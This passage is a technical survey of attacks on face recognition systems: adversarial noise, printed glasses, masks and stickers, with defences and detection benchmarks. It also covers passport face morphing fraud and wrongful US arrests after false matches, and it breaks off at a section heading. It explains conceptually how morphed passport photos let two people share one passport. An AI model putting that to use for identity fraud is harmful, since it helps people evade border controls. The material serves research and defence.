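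A test on embeddings avoids this problem. Noise designed on a FaceNet network trained on a different photo collection worked against the original FaceNet 94% of the time. Noise worked only about half the time between ArcFace networks that shared training photographs but had different architectures. Architecture therefore seems to matter for noise, but the difference largely disappeared with masks. A company that builds its product on a public network may be giving attackers both the architecture and most of the parameters.

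Accessories were sometimes a stronger attack than noise. When VGGFace compared embeddings and the attacker knew neither its architecture nor its training data, noise dodged recognition 26% of the time, compared with 79% for glasses, 67% for masks and 56% for stickers. On FaceNet, noise and glasses were about equal, at 55% and 54%. The published tables have no control with plain accessories, so some of these recognition failures may have come from covering the face alone, as many of FaceNet's did in the forehead-patch experiment. Impersonation with accessories succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases where the attacker did not know the recogniser.

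### One pattern for many photographs

To find a pattern *p* that works on *N* photographs, FACESEC looks for

$$\max_{p}\; \min_{i=1,\dots,N}\; J(x_i \text{ with } p,\; l_i)$$

where *J* is the recogniser's cost for photograph *xᵢ* with its correct name *lᵢ*. Each step improves the pattern for whichever photograph it currently affects least, so the search can't settle for a pattern that works very well on a few people and not at all on the rest.

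When 20 photographs shared a pattern and the attacker had full knowledge, the average dodging rate against the classifiers fell to 10% for noise, 14% for stickers and 20% for glasses, but only to 71% for masks. The mask covers a large area and the attacker can choose only 128 colours for it, which probably makes it harder to tailor to a single photograph. Shared patterns worked better against recognisers that compared embeddings, at 38% for noise, 79% for glasses and 97% for masks. Tong and colleagues measured these rates on the same photographs they used to design the patterns, so the rates do not show how well a shared mask would work for a new wearer.

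### Adversarial training

The most common defence against noise is adversarial training, which shows the network attacked images together with the correct answers. In the notation used earlier for adversarial noise, it looks for network parameters *θ* that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,l)}\Bigl[\;\max_{|n| \le \varepsilon}\; J(\theta,\, x+n,\, l)\Bigr]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the noise *n* that increases the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than *ε*. The outer part is the developer's problem of keeping the average loss low despite that noise.

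The developer takes a small batch of photographs and computes noise against the network in its current state. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. If a step moves a pixel value beyond the limit, the method brings it back to the limit. The developer then adjusts the network so that it correctly names the people in the noisy photographs. This makes the old noise less harmful, so the developer has to compute new noise for the next batch. With seven noise steps per batch, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

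This may not protect against glasses, as an invented example shows. Suppose that changing every pixel value by one level in its most harmful direction moves the match score by one unit, so that noise of 8 levels moves it by 8 units. Frames cover 6.5% of the image, and suppose they change the pixels there by 128 levels. If every pixel mattered equally, the frames would move the score by 0.065 × 128, or about 8.3 units, and a network that could withstand the noise would nearly withstand the frames. But if the area under the frames accounts for 30% of the network's sensitivity, they move the score by about 38 units.

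Training on noise reduces the network's total sensitivity but doesn't necessarily spread the remaining sensitivity evenly over the face. Real networks also don't respond in proportion to the size of a change. The training covers only images in which each pixel is within 8 brightness levels of a real photograph, and a face with brightly coloured glasses frames is far outside that range.

### Eyeglass frames against noise defences

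*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested this with digital versions of the 2016 frames. The attacker had full knowledge of the target network, a VGGFace classifier that recognised ten celebrities with 98.94% accuracy.

After adversarial training on noise, the best versions correctly identified fewer than 40% of faces under a strong eyeglass attack and fewer than 70% without an attack. Wu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy without an attack as about 20%, but a drop from 98.94% to below 70% is at least 29 percentage points.

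They also tried randomised smoothing. This defence makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, and returns the name that the network gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\bigl(f(x + r) = c\bigr), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here *f* is the network, *c* a possible name, *r* the random noise and *σ* its strength. Wu and colleagues had the network vote on 1,000 noisy copies of each photograph. A faint computed pattern changes few of the votes, but brightly coloured eyeglass frames remain visible in every copy. Accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak eyeglass attacks, and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

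Both defences protected against noise but not against face-region attacks. In one test, noise of up to 8 levels reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, while a version trained on noise kept 74%. Against another form of noise, accuracy was 83% with smoothing and 3% without a defence.

### Training with rectangles

Wu and colleagues then kept adversarial training but replaced the noise with a coloured rectangle covering about 10% of the image. They slid a grey rectangle over each photograph to find where it harmed recognition most, then computed the most harmful colours for that position. They did not use the shape of glasses in training, because attackers could easily avoid a defence that only works against one known accessory.

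The new classifiers resisted the frames much better. They also resisted square patches designed to make anyone look like one chosen person. The table shows the share of faces each classifier still identified correctly with the best version of each defence.

| Defence | No patch | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Training on noise | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
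| Randomised smoothing | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| Training on rectangles | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 81.24% | 24.19% |

Against small patches, the noise defences were worse than no defence. Training on rectangles kept accuracy above 97% for patches covering up to 15% of the image, but the protection fell sharply between 20% and 25%. This training had little effect on accuracy for unaltered faces, which was between 97.45% and 98.72% in the main test set, depending on the version.

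Training on rectangles gave no protection against noise. With changes of up to 2 levels, the rectangle-trained versions had accuracies of 33% to 41%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 44%. At 8 levels they failed every time. The experiments with warped faces showed that training on noise did not fully protect recognisers against moved landmarks either. A developer could train on several kinds of change together, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

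Tong and colleagues retrained their five classifiers with rectangles and attacked them again. The retrained VGGFace identified more than 70% of people correctly despite computed glasses or stickers, but masks still fooled it easily. Dodging attacks with masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained classifiers. The mask pattern covers about a quarter of the image before the software fits it to the face, and protection against square patches had collapsed at that size. Size does not fully explain the results, because the same training cut the success of masks against FaceNet from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. A good result for one accessory on one network is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

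### What presentation attack detection catches

Presentation attack detection checks whether the face in front of the camera is live and undisguised, and the system can refuse the attempt if it isn't. The software checks for signs such as the edge of a sheet of paper, distorted colours or the interference pattern that appears when a camera films a screen. The defences above are instead meant to make the recogniser give the right answer despite the attack.

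Passive detection uses only the picture or video. Active detection also requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices add hardware that measures depth or infrared light. A printed photograph fails many of these tests, but someone wearing printed glasses has a live, moving, three-dimensional face. The software will detect that person only if it also treats the glasses as a disguise.

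Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of honest users. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it was set to reject 1% of honest users. The algorithms had separate functions for detecting impersonation and detecting dodging.

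| Attack | Missed as impersonation | Missed as dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen held up to the camera | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Types that NIST did not disclose | 1.2% to 13% | 0% to 62% |

No single algorithm achieved all these results, and most did much worse. The figures for silicone masks come from only 207 pictures. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well, so readers cannot tell whether the others included printed glasses or makeup. The protective masks had no facial features printed on them, unlike the patterned mask by Zolfi and colleagues.

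At a setting strict enough to miss no more than 1% of attacks of the hardest undisclosed impersonation type, the best algorithm rejected 20% of honest users. Combining the scores of four algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation and most kinds of dodging. Many algorithms also made fewer errors with video than with a single picture, although there were few attack videos.

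The US Department of Homeland Security has tested passive and active systems against preset limits for how often they missed attacks and how often they rejected honest users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 passive systems met the limit for missed attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of honest users.

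Results can vary considerably between tests. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports Idemia's claim that its software caught every attack in a Homeland Security test. The two tests may have used different software, different attacks or both.

Ngan and colleagues did not test injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a file, such as an image of a warped or generated face, directly into the system. Physical attacks may also pass. AT3D, the printed piece of face, got past anti-spoofing checks, according to its researchers.

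### Detecting physical and digital attacks together

Developers usually train one detector for objects in front of the camera and another for altered images. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* that this leaves systems vulnerable to unknown attacks and makes them harder to deploy. They built a collection of 697,347 videos covering 2,875 people and 54 types of attack, 14 physical and 40 digital.

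Liu and colleagues applied the full range of attacks to every person, so that a detector can't do well just by memorising which faces are fake. They think a single dividing line between real and fake faces is inadequate, because a silicone mask and a generated portrait have very little in common. Their own detector instead uses several criteria, from coarse to fine, and selects the ones that suit each image.

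An attacker can still choose a method that was not in the training data. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) tested a joint detector on such methods:

| Type absent from training | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic makeup | 74.23% | 25.77% |
| Makeup for impersonation | 72.45% | 27.55% |
| Makeup that obscures the face | 89.73% | 10.27% |
| Digital edits to facial attributes | 72.36% | 27.64% |

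An earlier detector was 61.73% accurate on makeup, so this is progress, but an error rate above 25% is high for a security check. The detector did best on makeup that obscures the face, and the discreet makeup in the corridor experiment was probably closer to the cosmetic kind. Making the detector more sensitive to cosmetics will also make it reject honest people who wear them every day.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, likewise write that detectors often overlook attacks that differ greatly from common ones. Their detector uses specialised components to pick up subtler differences between types of fake face, and is trained to separate real faces from fake ones more clearly. This may reduce the problem, but no dataset can include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

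### Safeguards at the camera

A simpler defence is to raise the match threshold. This makes impersonation harder, but it also makes dodging easier and rejects more honest users. The threshold may be less strict than it seems. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that for the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between demographically similar people as between random pairs. At that ratio, a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 random pairs would allow about one in 900 similar pairs. An attacker who can choose a target will probably choose a similar person, so operators should test the threshold on similar pairs too.

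Asking people to remove glasses, hats and masks stops attacks that depend on those objects, but not attacks that use makeup, projected light or an altered image file. Removing them takes most people only a few seconds, but some can't read the screen without their glasses, and others cover their hair for religious reasons or wear a mask for their health. This defence also doesn't work with street cameras, which film people without giving them instructions.

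Using several frames or cameras hinders attacks that work only from one angle. A verification system can require a match in most frames rather than just one. This will not stop a disguise that works in every frame, as two of the 2016 impersonations did. It also requires honest users to hold still for longer.

The system can counter dodging by raising an alarm even when only a few frames match. If a disguise works in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one correct match in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if each frame also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a passer-by to someone on the watchlist, checking 20 frames raises the chance of a false alarm to about 2%. Consecutive frames are usually very similar, so both increases would be smaller in practice.

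Limiting the number of attempts hinders attackers who refine a pattern by trial and error. A limit of five attempts, with no match scores shown, would have made the searches behind the Face++ glasses and the forehead patch impractical. A limit also helps against an attack that rarely works. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 14% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds over 99% of the time. But an attacker can still design the pattern on another recogniser, which is why Tong and colleagues consider transfer more practical than repeated queries. A limit can also lock out honest users in poor light, and someone could use up their attempts to lock them out deliberately.

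A human reviewer can catch many attacks that fool only the recogniser. An attendant would probably notice a forehead patch or bold face paint, and would be unlikely to mistake Lujo Bauer for Milla Jovovich. Discreet makeup is much harder to spot.

Review also takes time, and most of the people it delays will be honest. If the software wrongly flags 1% of honest users and one person in 10,000 is an attacker, staff will check about 100 honest people for every attacker. Reviewers are least useful when the altered image looks like an ordinary photograph of the person in front of them, which can happen with a passport photo blended from two faces.

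## Passport photos that blend two people

A face morph is an image that blends the faces of two people so that it matches both. If it gets into a passport, both of them can travel on it. *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how the fraud works. A man with no criminal record blends his photograph with that of a man whose criminal record prevents him from travelling. The first man applies for a passport with the blend, and the passport officer approves it because it looks enough like earlier photographs of him. He then gives the passport to the second man, who also looks enough like the photograph to get through border control.

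The passport itself is genuine, so watermarks and special inks don't reveal the fraud.

Like the warps and generated edits, a morph changes the shape and position of facial features. The traditional method moves the landmarks of both faces to intermediate positions and mixes the colours, while newer methods use generative models. Unlike the printed glasses, a morph does not have to be optimised against a recogniser, so the people involved don't need to know anything about the system at the border.

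The traveller also wears no disguise, so presentation attack detection at the gate finds a live, uncovered face. The alteration is in the stored photograph, which an official has already approved.

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack with a story about a wanted man who asks a friend for help. Their research group's page at the University of Bologna, *Face morphing*, describes the 2014 work as the first to show that face recognisers are very sensitive to morphs, which are photos that blend two people. Ferrara and Franco (2022) explain that the weak point is the automated border gate, which compares a live face with the photo in the passport's chip, and write that several later studies confirmed the problem.

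### Halfway between two faces

A blend can match two people for the same reason that a photograph edited for privacy can match both its owner and the target. If two strangers' embeddings are at right angles, an image exactly midway scores about 0.71 with each, far above the threshold of 0.4. In general, if the two embeddings are an angle *φ* apart, the midpoint's score with each of them is

$$\cos\frac{\varphi}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}}$$

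The gate, however, compares the blend with a new photograph of the traveller, not with the two photographs that went into it. In the earlier example, the new photograph scored only 0.64 against an ordinary photograph of the same person. If the difference between the old and new photographs has nothing to do with the other person's face, the two effects multiply, and the new photograph scores 0.64 × 0.71, or about 0.45, against the blend, which is just enough for a match.

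The embeddings of real blends also do not lie exactly at the midpoint. The network is nonlinear, so averaging two faces does not average their embeddings. The blended face has its own proportions and skin, and part of its embedding points in a direction that belongs to neither person. It may also resemble one of them more than the other. The table shows what happens if the blend lies 30 degrees from the midpoint, in a direction unrelated to either person.

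| Invented case | New photo against an ordinary photo of the same person | Against an exact midpoint | Against a blend 30 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers (score 0 with each other) | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Two lookalikes (score 0.3 with each other) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Two strangers, better recogniser | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The strangers' blend now narrowly fails, while the lookalikes' blend still passes. Blending similar faces also makes the photo harder for human officers to detect. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, write that an alert official would usually notice a blend of a man and a woman, but would find it much harder to detect a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race.

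### Why better recognisers still accept morphs

The recogniser in the last row of the table is better at matching people to themselves, which also raises the blend's score. The blend contains much of the traveller's face, so a recogniser that matches faces well despite ageing and bad light will detect more of the resemblance.

The operator could raise the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would reject every blend in the table and still accept an ordinary traveller who scores 0.64. But a higher threshold would also reject honest travellers with poor photographs, and operators usually choose a threshold to keep out strangers, who score far lower than blends. Standard accuracy tests do not include blends, so a developer can do very well in them without getting any better at rejecting blends.

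NIST's continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, measures this weakness as the share of morphs that match both contributors at a threshold allowing one false match in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in May 2026 for five leading developers (Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC). Over seven years, their algorithms improved to miss far fewer genuine matches, but their resistance to morphs improved little, if at all.

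At the same workshop, Annalisa Franco, one of the researchers behind the 2014 paper, was slightly more hopeful. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, her early results indicate that recognisers are getting better at dealing with morphs, although the morphs are changing too. She measures how many photographs of the contributors match a morph, and on how many recognisers, so her results may differ from NIST's.

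Twins cause a similar problem. In slides from 2025, NIST showed that recent algorithms from Idemia and Paravision falsely matched both a pair of twins and a pair of sisters, at thresholds that allow fewer than one false match in two million. A system that accepts a sister's face is unlikely to reject a photo that is half the traveller's own face. Ngan hopes that if developers build algorithms that can tell twins apart, the morphing problem may largely disappear, since both tasks require noticing small differences between very similar faces.

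### What people notice

People who check passports usually have to match the faces of strangers, which people do poorly even when the photos are unaltered. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, by Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), 28 participants compared pairs of photos and decided whether both showed the same person. When one photo was an equal blend of two people and the other showed one of those two, participants accepted the pair as a match in 68% of trials.

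In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about morphs and let them answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". Participants accepted only 21% of the equal blends. Some of the improvement may come from the extra answer, which reminded them in every trial that the picture could be a morph. Biometric Update's account of a 2026 talk by David Robertson gives a much smaller improvement of 10 percent, but this may refer to a different experiment.

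These morphs were also fairly crude. Many had a ghostly second outline around the hair, and participants were told to look for it. *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of image and found that tips and practice helped a great deal. During the practice, participants correctly picked the morph from a pair of photographs 89% of the time.

Kramer and colleagues repeated the training experiment with 80 people and retouched morphs that had no such outlines. Participants picked the morph from a pair only 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and did not improve over 20 attempts even though they were told the right answer after each one. New tips about smooth skin and irregular hair did not help either. The earlier training therefore seems to have worked only because the morphs had visible flaws, which a careful fraudster would remove.

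Kramer and colleagues also had people compare morphs with a live person, as a border officer does, and concluded that people accepted the morphs often enough to be a serious concern for security agencies. A simple computer model detected the morphs better than the participants did.

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but professionals are not clearly better. Kramer and colleagues cite a study by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni in which most morphs went undetected and border guards detected no more of them than university students and employees did.

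Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of professionals, reported in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*. They recruited border guards, passport and visa officers, document examiners and other specialists from more than 40 countries. In one experiment, 469 of them compared a suspect photograph with one taken at an automated border gate. In another, 410 judged a photograph on its own. Two researchers had retouched the morphs, and some of the pictures had been printed and scanned, as happens with paper applications. The specialists missed a sizeable number of morphs and did worse than the four automatic detectors they were compared with.

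Morphs are probably harder to detect at a real border. The participants knew they were looking for morphs, and nearly half of the suspect photographs in the two-photo experiment were morphs. A border officer who has never knowingly seen a morph has much less reason to suspect one, and may be hurried by a queue of travellers.

Robertson suggests giving the first check at the border to "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for matching unfamiliar faces. Unlike training, this relies on selecting staff who already have the ability.

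### Detection from one photograph

A passport office that receives a new application may have only the submitted photograph. The software then has to look for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd shapes around the irises and nostrils. NIST calls the share of morphs the software misses the morph miss rate, and the share of genuine photographs it flags the false detection rate.

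*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, July 2020) found that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector that missed only 5% of one set of morphs, but the university had also developed the method that produced them. The detector missed many more after the pictures had been printed and scanned. Most other detectors flagged most of the scanned photographs, whether they were morphs or not.

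The best detectors have improved a lot, but they can still miss most morphs made with software they weren't trained on. According to NIST figures from August 2025, the best single-photo detectors, set to flag 1% of genuine photographs, can catch every morph if their training included morphs made with the same software. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall to well below 40%. A passport office doesn't know which software a fraudster has used, so the lower figure is the safer guide.

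Camera noise is another possible clue that a photo is a morph. In Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, Christoph Busch, a biometrics professor in Norway, explains that every camera leaves its own faint noise pattern in a photograph, and that a morph contains a mixture of two patterns. Checking for this mixture should work best on original image files.

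### Detection with a live photograph

At a border gate, the software also has a photo that the gate has just taken, which cannot be a morph. It can check whether the two photos show the same person instead of searching one of them for traces of a particular morphing program. NIST found that the best two-photo detectors caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, and their results depended much less on whether the morphing software was familiar.

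In May 2026, Ngan presented a result for one of the leading two-photo detectors. It caught about 72% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%.

If one traveller in 10,000 had a morphed passport, the detector would flag about 139 honest travellers for each morph it caught. It would stop several times as many honest people as face comparison does, since the best recognisers wrongly reject only about 0.3% of genuine pairs of border photographs. NIST's summary table now uses a stricter false detection rate of 0.3%, which would still mean about 30 false flags for every morphed passport.

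Staff would then have to examine the flagged photographs, and the human studies suggest that they often couldn't tell which ones were morphs. Ngan therefore proposes running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

A related technique, demorphing, is meant to recover the second face. If a passport photograph blends two people and the gate has a picture of one of them, software can remove that person's contribution and roughly reconstruct the other's face. This could give investigators a lead on the accomplice as well as a reason to stop the traveller. NIST has added a demorphing test to its evaluation.

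### Documented cases

The best-known case was a protest in September 2018. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022), citing the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, describes how German activists blended a photograph of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, with one of a member of their group. German authorities then issued a genuine passport with the blended photograph. This showed that a morph could pass the application process, without either woman needing to use the passport at a border.

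Busch also cites a September 2021 report by the Slovenian police that travellers were using such photos. The police had detected more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in the previous 12 months. Albanian citizens were travelling on Slovenian passports towards Canada, via Vienna and Warsaw, as part of a paid service.

Estimates of the total differ widely. Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have found more than 1,000 morphed passports, but it cites no official source. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that iMARS, a European research project, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. About half had never discovered a morph, and the rest had found between one and five each. That makes about 50 cases at most, only slightly more than the Slovenian police found at one airport in a year.

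Both figures could be true if a few border posts on popular smuggling routes find most of the cases. They could also reflect how hard each agency looks. People found most of the morphs in the survey without software, so an agency that has found none may have missed them. Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence of morphs is unknown, and that traditional border and immigration checks revealed the cases detected so far.

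Suspected morphs have also appeared in applications that people send from their phones. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* (2025), Jason Prince, an official at Australia's Department of Home Affairs, showed examples from an app for electronic travel authorities. The inner faces of several travellers appear to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. These were not passport photographs, and the department could not be certain they were morphs because it did not have the original pictures.

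### Taking the photograph at the office

NIST's 2025 guidance recommends keeping morphs out of passports. The most reliable way is for an official to take the photograph, or watch it being taken, when the person applies, so that the applicant has no chance to submit an altered file. Ngan and Grother also discuss photo booths and certified photographers that send pictures directly to the passport office, but consider these less trustworthy than a supervised photograph.

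After the activists' protest, the German government adopted a law in 2020 requiring passport applicants to have their photograph taken at the passport office or submitted digitally by a photographer, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*, which cites Reuters. The second option protects against morphs only if the photographer is honest and nobody can change the file in transit.

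For offices that still accept applicants' own pictures, Ngan and Grother recommend combining several checks. When someone renews a passport, the office can compare the new photograph with all the earlier ones and also search its whole database. In that search, an ordinary photograph should return the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph may return two different people, both with high but lower scores than usual. If several checks point to a morph, the office can reject the photograph and ask the applicant to come in for a new one.

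At the border, an officer who suspects a morph can take a better photograph of the traveller and compare it with the passport photo again. In the invented example, an honest traveller would score 0.64 or more, and someone with a morphed passport about 0.45. But ageing, injury or plastic surgery can also lower a score, so Ngan and Grother treat a low score as stronger evidence of a morph when the passport is fairly new. They also advise looking for scars, moles and differences in the ears.

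Taking passport photographs under supervision does not remove morphs from passports already in use, some of which will remain valid for years. It also does not protect a country's border from passports that other countries issued using photographs submitted by applicants. Fingerprints can help in both cases if the passport contains them. Passport offices usually collect fingerprints in person, so the chip should hold the applicant's fingerprints, which will not match those of a second traveller who resembles the photograph.

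## False matches and wrongful arrests

People make morphed passport photos to cause false matches, but police in the United States have also arrested innocent people after accidental ones. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida ran the searches that led to Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly accused Angela Lipps, and a detective in Florence, Kentucky, wrongly accused Alain Vizcay Osorio. Court papers and news reports describe all four cases as ordinary errors, not as attacks on a face recognition system.

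### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach kept asking a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the sheriff's office searched Florida's shared face database, apparently with these pictures, and reported a "93% match on facial features" with Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

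These details are one side's allegations. They come from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which opened Dillon's lawsuit against the police. The ACLU, a civil-rights organisation, represents him.

The 93% was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. If a search returns ten different people who all score over 90%, at most one of them is the person in the picture, so their average chance of being that person is at most 10%. The Florida database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so at one false match per million comparisons, a search would produce about 38 false matches. According to the ACLU of Florida, the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

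The investigator then gathered evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. On the phone, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager called the suspect a regular customer, which was unlikely to describe Dillon, who lived 300 miles away.

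The ACLU alleges that the investigator left all of this out when he applied for an arrest warrant. The application included the 93% match and a photo lineup in which the manager picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was 100% sure. She had not heard everything the man said to the girl, and more than two months had passed. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Dillon's lawyers argue in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that if the application had included the full facts, no reasonable magistrate would have found probable cause, the legal grounds needed for an arrest.

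Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69 days, but its own dates are 59 days apart.)

### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park, then found out it was stolen. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that a deputy searched for the seller using surveillance video and the fake Georgia identity card the seller had given the buyer. The search returned a score of 85% for Richardson, who lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina.

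In this case, the police had two witnesses, the buyer and his brother, who had met the culprit in person. According to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the sheriff's office said that each had spent about 30 minutes with the seller and that both picked Richardson from a lineup. The office disputes the description of the arrest as an AI error. Prosecutors said that the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause.

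Both witnesses were wrong. Timecards showed that Richardson had been at work in North Carolina when the car was sold, and his lawyer had tried for months to present this evidence. Richardson says the police never checked whether he had been in Florida.

Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his* reports that he spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and about 50 in Jacksonville. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* gives 53 days for Jacksonville, for a total of 86. Reports of "more than 50 days" include only the time in Florida. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

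### Angela Lipps

Fargo police were looking for a woman who had used a fake military identity card to withdraw large sums from a bank. A facial recognition search using surveillance video pointed to Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* does not give a score for the match. The officer in charge appears to have compared the video only with her social media accounts and driving-licence photo before approving the arrest.

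Finding a resemblance in that check added little evidence, because a recogniser picks people whose faces resemble the one in the picture. Lipps's bank records were independent of the search, and they showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the fraud was taking place in Fargo. Her lawyer asked for them only after her arrest.

The ACLU dates Lipps's arrest to July 2025, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, so she was held for between just under five months and just under six. Biometric Update variously reports four, five and six months, and says she spent four of them in Tennessee before her transfer to North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the case but can bring it again. Lipps lost her house, her car and her dog. She has since sued, alleging that the police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

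### Alain Vizcay Osorio

The fourth case began in August 2024, when a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The security camera got a clear view of his face, so image quality does not explain the case. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account on a Spanish-language legal news site, a detective's search returned a police booking photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name. The detective concluded that the profile was also Osorio's, but the court record does not explain why.

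In the pictures filed in court, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, hair, features and skin tone differed. The detective still swore that they matched and that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools", without mentioning face recognition. The available accounts don't give a similarity score.

Police arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida on 9 January 2025. He spent 15 days in custody before he got bail. Prosecutors permanently dropped the charges in May, after he proved that he had been working in Nebraska on the day of the attempted fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, but Diario Judicial's exact dates are probably more reliable.

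### The Kentucky ruling

Osorio sued the detective, who asked the court to decide the case in his favour without hearing evidence. On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

The detective had also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they have violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had ruled out relying on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that established rules against unreliable evidence and false statements were enough, and that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem anyway. Meredith imagined a detective who points a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, at passers-by and asks for a warrant when it answers yes. He wrote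 that face recognition is probably more reliable, but that trusting it without question is not very different in principle.

The ruling is narrower than these words suggest. At this stage the judge has to assume that Osorio's allegations are true, and the detective, who denies wrongdoing, could still get immunity once there is evidence. The false impression given by the warrant application also mattered, because a valid warrant normally defeats a claim of wrongful arrest unless an officer got it by misleading the judge who issued it.

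A lineup identification can change the outcome of a wrongful arrest lawsuit. Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and a lineup in which the victim picked her photograph. In August 2025, another federal judge dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Her lawyer planned to appeal.

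### How a lineup repeats the error

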